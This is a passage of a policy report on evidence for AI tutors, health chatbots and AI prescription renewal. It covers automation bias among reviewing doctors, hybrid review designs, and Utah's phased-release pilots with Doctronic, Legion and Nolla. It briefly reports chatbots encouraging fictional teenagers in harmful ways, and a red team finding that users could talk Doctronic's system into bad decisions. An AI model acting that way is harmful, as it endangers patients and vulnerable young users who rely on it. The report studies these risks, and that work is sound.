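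A trial in Nigeria had a better result. De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly offered secondary school pupils a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Those offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the other pupils, a substantial gain for six weeks. But teachers guided the sessions and the other pupils got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers and the additional hours.

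University students have also done well with AI that teachers designed. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a physics course in which an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain on a wider scale. These results may not hold for a 12-year-old using a general chatbot at home. Even among college students in science and technology, 46% use AI as a shortcut to answers, according to surveys cited in the first paper. In a British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils did well with Google's LearnLM, but human tutors approved its messages first, so the trial is evidence about AI that supports human tutors.

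Under England's product standards, an AI tutor should start with hints, which fits these results. The American chatbot laws have no such rule, even though Bastani's experiment found a measurable loss from unrestricted help.

### Is a narrower tool safer?

Several of these experiments gave the same AI model different instructions. The more structured version did better in Breda's symptom interviews, Tan's appointment preparation and Bastani's maths lessons. In the health studies it asked for more information before answering, and in the maths study it made the pupil work before seeing a solution.

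The evidence is weaker for another kind of restriction, limiting the subjects an AI may discuss. ChatGPT Health, a dedicated health feature, underrated the urgency of half the emergencies in its test. Some of the chatbots that encouraged Clark's fictional teenagers were sold for therapy. A tool limited to stomach pain can still advise a patient having a heart attack to sleep it off if it doesn't check for chest symptoms.

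In these studies, AI does best at referral and appointment preparation, partly because a professional sees the patient soon afterwards. AI therapy has shown promising results for adults, though staff monitored it in the leading trial. AI does worst with real users when it gives open-ended advice on what is wrong and how urgent it is. A maths tutor that withholds answers appears to avoid harm, but that is a lower standard than improving what a child can do alone.

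### Who was not in the trials

Researchers often excluded the people whom the laws are most concerned to protect.

| Study | Task | Among those excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | History-taking | Under-18s, pregnant patients, anyone seeking help for mental health, patients whose main language was not English |
| Tan and colleagues | Preparing for a visit | Under-18s, pregnant people, people with known mental health disorders, people who did not speak English |
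| Chen and colleagues | Advice before a visit | Children, patients who came without booking online |
| Heinz and colleagues | Therapy | Under-18s, people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis |

Caution in an early trial is reasonable, but excluding a whole group leaves its members without evidence about their own care. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a statement from Mount Sinai, whose researchers ran the ChatGPT Health test, lists children's care and use in languages other than English as subjects for future work.

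Studies can underrepresent some groups even when their members are eligible to take part. More than half of the urgent care visits at the clinic where AMIE was tested were by patients over 60, but only 39% of the study's participants were 50 or older. Participants had to use a computer because the study did not allow phones. In Sichuan, younger and employed patients were more likely to try the chatbot, so the average result is least informative about older people and those without work.

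A company cannot rely on such exclusions once its product is on sale. Brodeur and colleagues screened patients' records before inviting them, but two patients who had started talking to AMIE turned out to have different concerns from the ones on file, one about pregnancy and the other about mental health. The researchers removed both from the study.

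## Does a professional in between catch the AI's mistakes?

Rules that allow AI only to support a professional rely on the professional to notice and correct its mistakes. Illinois lets a therapist use an AI-written treatment plan because the therapist reviews it first, and Anthropic lets a clinic pass on Claude's medical advice if a qualified person has checked it. If reviewers miss most errors, patients get much the same advice as from an unsupervised chatbot, and may trust it more because a doctor approved it.

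Automation bias, which FDA cites in its guidance on urgent decisions, can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or to miss a problem that the software did not flag. For example, if a prescription checker doesn't warn about a dangerous interaction, the doctor may prescribe both drugs without looking them up. Most experiments with doctors test whether they follow bad advice, so these experiments provide less evidence about what doctors miss.

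People relied too much on automation long before chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch may spend less effort on the one that a machine seems to be handling. If this is right, telling staff to be careful will do little while they are still too busy to check.

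### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

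Half of the advice in the first group was unaltered, so the loss on the flawed cases alone was probably larger. The doctors had about 12 minutes per case, which is more than many reviewers get at work. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

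| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They could have reached the right answer from the image alone. The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a hospital should accept from a real product, so it does not show how often patients would be harmed.

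*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) comes closer to measuring that overall risk. In its randomised trial, pathologists reviewed lung samples both with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total, and rose more often than it fell. This percentage includes the many observations in which the AI was right. It is therefore consistent with the mammogram results, because a tool that is seldom wrong will cause few errors overall even if doctors rarely catch its mistakes.

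### Does it help to show the evidence?

The FDA exempts some decision-support software partly because a professional can examine the basis for its recommendations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what doctors do when they can check an AI's sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology first answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

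CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The researchers did not plant any errors, so CORA's mistakes were its own.

Citations made doctors more likely to accept CORA's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with a misleading citation may have been harder. Still, the result weakens the case for treating visible evidence as a safeguard, because a doctor can read a genuine source and become more confident in a wrong answer.

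Other kinds of explanation have not reliably protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had seen a misleading answer did no better after they also saw the model's reasoning.

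Warnings from other AI models have had better results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

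The rating showed doctors what to check, unlike a general warning to be careful. But models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would all make. A green light on a wrong recommendation could also make a doctor less likely to check it.

### Can reviewers keep their skills?

A professional who stops practising a task may become worse at judging the AI's work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

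A fall of this size matters because better detection reduces patients' later risk of bowel cancer and death. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign the AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that there is still little evidence on whether such tools improve or weaken doctors' skills over time.

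If the loss of skill is real, a hospital may not notice it while the AI is running, because the AI finds the growths that the doctor would have missed. The loss would appear when the AI failed or when a doctor had to judge whether the AI was right. Hospitals could check for it by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking the results. Trainees may need more of these unaided examinations, since a doctor who has always worked with AI has no earlier skill to fall back on.

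### A checker in the background

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied the tool, AI Consult, which runs in the background as a clinician records symptoms, a diagnosis and a treatment. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to look at a red warning before continuing but still makes the decision.

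The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who rated visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access to the tool. However, patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, so both organisations had an interest in the result.

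In the mammogram experiment, radiologists saw the AI's answer before giving their own. At Penda, the clinician commits to a plan and the AI then checks it for faults. If the AI misses a fault, the patient is usually no worse off than without the AI, unless the clinician has grown careless by relying on it to catch mistakes. A false warning can still mislead her, but warnings interrupt only some visits, so she has more reason to stop and think about each one.

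Penda needed several attempts to reach this design. Its first system gave reminders based on fixed decision trees, which could not cover the variety of patients' problems. After an early language-model version, the team concluded that the tool had to intervene at the right moments without causing alert fatigue, in which staff see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. The team also had to work closely with clinicians to get them to use the tool. Another clinic that installed the same software without that work might benefit less.

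Whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first may matter less than Penda's results suggest. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Penda's tool also differs in that it directs the clinician's attention to particular problems and otherwise does not intervene.

### Splitting the task between AI and a professional

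The AI can also do part of a task directly and leave the riskier part for a professional to approve. Google's g-AMIE, a version of the AMIE system tested at the Boston clinic, interviews the patient but does not give individual medical advice. It then sends a doctor a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The doctor can edit all of these before the patient receives any advice. In this report's terms, the interview is direct action and the advice is support use. The doctor can review the case later in the day, whereas in Boston a doctor had to watch every conversation live.

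*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, an AI that interviews patients but is barred from giving medical advice, and whose cases a doctor then reviews. The study used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. It compared g-AMIE with primary care doctors and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all of whom took histories under the same ban. An evaluator found definite medical advice in none of g-AMIE's conversations, 15% of the doctors' and 5% of the other group's. The final decisions after a doctor's review were also better when g-AMIE had done the interview.

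The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who normally give advice as they go and had to suppress the habit. Only one person rated compliance, and raters in the researchers' earlier work had disagreed about what counts as individual advice. "Chest pain like yours can have many causes" recommends nothing, but it might reassure one patient and frighten another.

A later review also does not remove the problem social workers face with AI-written notes. If g-AMIE never asks about a medicine, the medicine will not be in the summary, and a doctor who was not present has to notice that the question is missing. She can read the full conversation or call the patient, but either uses some of the time the arrangement is meant to save.

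In the British maths trial, human tutors reviewed every message drafted by Google's LearnLM before a pupil saw it, and could rewrite it until it was fit to send. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that the trial involved 165 secondary school pupils and 17 expert tutors. The tutors approved over 76% of the drafts with no changes or only tiny ones, such as deleting an emoji.

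Pupils helped by LearnLM under this supervision solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by human tutors alone. The trial was small, so the evidence that supervised AI did better than human tutors is weaker than the evidence that it did no worse.

A high approval rate can mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were careless. The tutors changed almost a quarter of the drafts more substantially, so they were not approving everything unread, but the rate does not show how many mistakes they missed. They could check the AI's work more easily than most of the reviewers described above, because a maths tutor can work out for herself whether two-thirds is larger than three-fifths and can see from the pupil's next reply whether the explanation worked.

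### When the AI does better than the doctor

Review is harder to justify for accuracy if the AI is better at the task than the reviewer. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information about a case, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive.

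EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

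The doctors were generalists working alone, and in practice many would refer such difficult patients to a specialist. A simulated case supplies the result of a physical examination as text, whereas in a clinic somebody has to press on the abdomen and judge whether it is tender. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and hide what embarrasses them. Every journal case involved a real illness, so these cases cannot show how often the system would order tests for a healthy person. The study did not measure treatment or its results.

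Dominic King, a doctor who runs Microsoft's health unit, made a similar criticism of older tests, telling Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026)). Asking questions one at a time is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, but it still doesn't involve a real patient. Microsoft plans to have patients use MAI-DxO at a Boston hospital, where researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently.

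Even so, a gap of 47 percentage points is too large to dismiss as an artefact of the test. Adding a doctor to a strong AI system also does not always improve its results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* reports that AI improved doctors' performance in two later trials, but that doctors with AI did not necessarily do better than AI alone.

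Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 83 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor reviews every diagnosis. She corrects 6 of the 17 errors but replaces 10 of the correct diagnoses with wrong ones, which leaves 79 correct. This is a practical concern, because the doctors in Chanda's study adopted CORA's correct answer in only 64.3% of the cases in which they had been wrong.

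But some errors do more harm than others. If the 6 errors that the doctor corrected would have killed someone and the 10 that she introduced only delayed treatment for a rash, the review was worth having. She may also have information that the system lacks, such as that the patient cannot afford the drug or stopped taking it last time. For both reasons, she could confirm the facts that the AI relied on, look for dangerous consequences and find out what the patient wants, rather than diagnose the case again. These are the areas where she is most likely to have knowledge that the AI lacks, but no trial described here tests this division of work.

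### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine both a recommendation and the reasons for it. A nurse who approves 40 drafts in 10 minutes has 15 seconds for each, which may be enough for an appointment reminder but not for a change of medicine. Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, asked 16 health professionals to review a year of simulated data on exercise, sleep and blood pressure. They valued AI summaries for making the data quicker to understand but worried about relying on the summaries too much. As with social workers' notes, a hospital cannot count all the time a summary saves and also assume that somebody checked it against the data.

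The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the AI, such as the original scan, a recording or a conversation with the patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify. But access to the original is not enough, since the radiologists in the mammogram study had it and still followed wrong suggestions. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's would at least show when they changed their minds, and a second person could check the most serious of those cases.

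Caseload matters partly because errors may be rare. If an AI system makes a serious mistake in one draft out of 200, a nurse who reviews 40 drafts a day will see about one a week, and she has to stay alert through about 199 sound drafts to catch it. The trials with planted errors don't reproduce these conditions, because half or nearly a third of the advice was wrong, depending on the trial. An employer could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding a few known ones to their queue, provided it removed any they missed before the drafts reached patients.

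Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse. The doctors in these experiments could reject the AI's advice without justifying themselves to a manager. At work, a refusal may take longer than an approval or, as with the highest risk scores in Allegheny County, require a supervisor. A doctor may also expect more blame for a mistake made by overruling the AI than for one made by following it. Employers can reduce this pressure by making refusal as quick as approval and by not treating a low approval rate as poor performance.

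## How can a task move from supervised to unsupervised AI?

Reviewing every AI output takes professionals' time, and a regulator who finds that review rarely changes anything may want to reduce it. *Phased release* means reducing human review of an AI system in steps, with each step depending on the system's results so far. The task moves from support use to direct action, even if the software stays the same.

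Utah was the first American state to try this with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that relaxes a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign, and the company must report its results.

### Renewing a prescription through Doctronic

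Doctronic runs a health chatbot and a video service with human doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, explains how the company's AI may renew prescriptions. The service launched in January 2026. A man who wants more of his blood-pressure drug, amlodipine, would go through these steps:

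1. Disclosure: Doctronic tells him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and where he can complain.
2. Identity check: an outside service confirms who he is, which also stops people from opening several accounts to collect extra tablets.
3. Proof of a prescription: he photographs the bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the dose. It then checks Surescripts, a national prescription database. If that shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
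4. Assessment: the AI confirms the drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, any side effects, interactions with his other medicines, recent changes in his health (including any laboratory tests he should have had), his allergies and his symptoms.
5. Decision: the AI applies clinical guidelines and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

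The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that AI generated the renewal and can refer it to a doctor. The AI may renew only about 190 approved drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug the law restricts because people may abuse it). After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

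Under the original agreement, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal after the pharmacy receives it. Doctors then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The AI therefore begins to act directly in the second phase, because although doctors still review every case, the patient may already have taken the tablets by the time they do.

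Every prescription still carries a doctor's name, but under the Doctronic agreement, Utah's licensing division will not enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI and acts only as the named prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* nevertheless states that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible are "untouched". An injured patient can still sue, but the named doctor may never have seen the case and faces less risk of discipline from the licensing division than an ordinary prescriber.

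### What the AI must achieve before review is reduced

Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figures for them, while Utah's agreement with Legion Health sets them. Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. According to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a clinician must take over in cases of suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

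Nolla Health, whose AI began prescribing for acne in autumn 2026, has a third set of conditions.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing some psychiatric drugs | Diagnosing and treating milder acne |
| Doctors review before release | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group (originally the first 250 patients) | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage, by two doctors |
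| Condition for moving on | Benchmarks without figures, and the office's approval | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |
| Doctors review afterwards | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | A random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, and its second allows at most nine in 1,000. An agreement rate alone counts a doctor who wanted one more blood test the same as a doctor who noticed suicidal thoughts that the AI had missed. Nolla's requirements handle this better, because a single missed hard stop prevents it from advancing, however high its agreement rate. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must block the prescription or send it to a human.

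After a serious adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and return its AI to full human review.

### What 250 cases can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no harmful errors. If the true rate of harmful errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^250, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. A system that made harmful errors in 1.2% of renewals would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing with a perfect record. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same rate.

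| Cases with no harmful error | Rate that could still be true | Harmful errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. But the calculation assumes reviewers notice every harmful error, which the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect. If reviewers notice only half of them, the limit after 250 cases doubles to about 2.4%.

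It also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250. Under Doctronic's original terms, 240 of them might have been renewing drugs such as antihistamines and only ten a blood thinner. Ten blood-thinner renewals without a harmful error would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. The office has since improved the rule by requiring each medication group to reach 250 prescriptions separately.

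Monthly sampling is a weak way to find rare harms. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made a harmful error in one of every 1,000, a 10% sample would have about a one-in-ten chance of including an error each month. The chance of including at least one over a year would be about 70%, but by then around 12 patients would have received a harmful renewal. Sampling is better at detecting a sudden rise in errors, such as a faulty update that affects one case in 20.

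Updates cause another problem, because the first 250 cases are evidence only about the version that doctors reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. That might help patients, but some of the extra approvals could be wrong, and the earlier cases would not show how many.

### Results to date

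In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those cases agreed 91% of the time. TechTarget reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor reviewed that 9% and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one doctor supported renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it.

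The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered the rest overly cautious. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable". The results suggest that the system is cautious, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors.

The 97% figure is also biased upward. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had not supported the AI, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer procedure would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor, who might object to a few of them. Even 97% would fall short of the 98% that Legion needs, and the first doctors' 91% is well below it.

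The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for its medical board, makes a better argument for the AI by reporting that doctors agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors often differ over whether to ask for a blood test, a 98% threshold may measure how similar the reviewers are as much as how safe the AI is.

### Why agreement is not the same as a good outcome

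In a letter of 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The College wanted studies to check whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

The AI and the reviewing doctor may both lack the same information about a patient. A memo of 6 May from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explains that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full health record may also show failing kidneys, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention such a change, the AI and the doctor may both approve the same harmful renewal, which will count as a success in the pilot.

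Disagreement can mislead too. A doctor who asks for another test may be protecting the patient or delaying a drug the patient needs. The only way to find out is to follow patients long enough to see whether their blood pressure stays under control, how many days they go without tablets and whether they end up in hospital.

The state has little evidence of this kind so far. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The AI may therefore start to act without prior review before anyone knows whether it helps patients.

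### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic programme in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

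Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before release and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory and invited it to review the pilot's data and future proposals.

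The reply is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it does less to answer the board's main concern, because the first phase is meant to prepare for later ones in which no doctor reassesses the patient before renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order but that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose that step until independent evidence supports it.

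The board's position also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients do not get. The office's May memo notes that in ordinary practice a covering doctor may approve refill requests from a queue with little attention to recent test results. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The memo also cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so without the AI, some patients may run out of tablets.

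But the memo concedes that these comparisons are incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's service also mostly treats long-term illness, where a patient's past results matter most. The office still decided not to require access to health records, because this would exclude people without a regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reasons given by those who decline.

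The dispute seems to have made the pilot safer. The office and the board now have a joint working group, and an independent evaluation of the data has begun. The state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The memo proposed further checks for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the AI would have to ask about bleeding and recent or planned surgery, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. The patient would also need up-to-date laboratory results.

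This last condition is hard to reconcile with the same memo's statement that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The inconsistency suggests the original list was less conservative than officials believed.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Under its current guidance, participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry suitable insurance or insure themselves.

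### Security weaknesses

The state's update also mentions a report by an outside "red team", testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They found potential vulnerabilities when people use the system with hostile intent. The office replied that the safeguards substantially limit the chance of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

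Those hard stops should work even if someone talks the chatbot into a bad decision. The identity check and the Surescripts search also provide some protection, since a persuasive message cannot change what an outside database contains. But agreement rates from ordinary patients are almost no evidence of how the system handles an attacker, so the state needs to test security separately at each phase.

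Patients can also defeat the assessment without technical skill, by denying a symptom such as dizziness. They can lie to doctors too, but a doctor who sees them may notice that they are unsteady, which the AI cannot do in a text conversation.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the state had approved three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. Nolla's acne pilot goes further, because its AI assesses a condition that no doctor has diagnosed and chooses the first treatment.

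ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that Nolla's system uses photographs of the face and structured questions, and can select only from creams and gels approved in advance, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The AI may not prescribe tablets or treat severe acne, and it must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. So the pilot leaves out teenagers, although acne is especially common among them.

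A renewal relies on a doctor's earlier judgement that the patient has the condition and can tolerate the drug, but a first prescription doesn't, so Nolla's AI could mistake another rash for acne and treat it. Utah compensates by choosing a condition where most mistakes are mild and reversible. The office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

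It is unclear whether these pilots also need federal permission. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that requires FDA review. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

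### A diagnostic device that works alone

The FDA has already authorised some software to diagnose without a clinician, and it asked for a different kind of evidence. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the back of the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without needing a doctor to interpret the images.

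Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. It enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The researchers decided in advance that the software had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. An independent reading centre established who had the disease by examining more detailed images than the software received.

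This avoids the shared blind spot in Utah's pilots, because the reading centre could see disease that the software's own photographs did not show. The software still missed about one in eight patients with the disease. FDA accepted this substantial error rate, which researchers had measured before the product went on sale. In Utah, the company's doctors estimate the error rate while patients are already using the service.

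The comparison is a little unfair to Utah, because reviewers can't check whether a renewal was right by looking at a detailed image. The retinopathy trial also measured accuracy and did not show that patients kept their sight. But Utah could borrow parts of the trial's method by setting numerical targets in advance and giving independent reviewers the patient's full health record.

Utah is considering how to regulate such systems permanently. One model in its slides resembles a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then supervise the AI as it does doctors. Another model would rely on structured clinical trials.

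### Teenagers and ElizaChat

Utah's first agreement, in 2024, covered a task that is much harder to release in phases. It was with ElizaChat, a company developing an app that schools can offer to teenage pupils to improve their mental wellness, according to The Enterprise's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* also lists an agreement with Dentacor, made before Doctronic's, for help diagnosing certain dental conditions. In 2025, HB 452 set general rules for mental health chatbots in Utah.

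A prescription renewal is a single decision, whereas a wellness chatbot's effect on a pupil builds up over many messages. Reviewing 250 conversations would help find dangerous replies about self-harm, but it would not show whether pupils had come to depend on the app.

A school releasing such an app in phases would have to count pupils followed over months, and the first phase would need to last at least a school term. The school could start with a small group, have a counsellor read the pupils' conversations, with their knowledge, and compare their mood, friendships and attendance with those of similar pupils without the app. Even if none of 250 pupils came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 12 pupils in a school of 1,000.

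## Where do the frameworks agree, and how do they sort the same tasks?

Utah's pilots combine several tests that other frameworks apply separately, such as how much harm a mistake would do and whether the patient can reach a doctor. Seven such criteria recur across device law, therapy law, child safety law, public service rules and developers' policies, but no framework uses all seven.

- Recipient: who gets the output first. FDA's exemption for decision-support software covers only software for professionals. England sets fewer requirements for products that only teachers use, and Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical advice before a patient relies on it.
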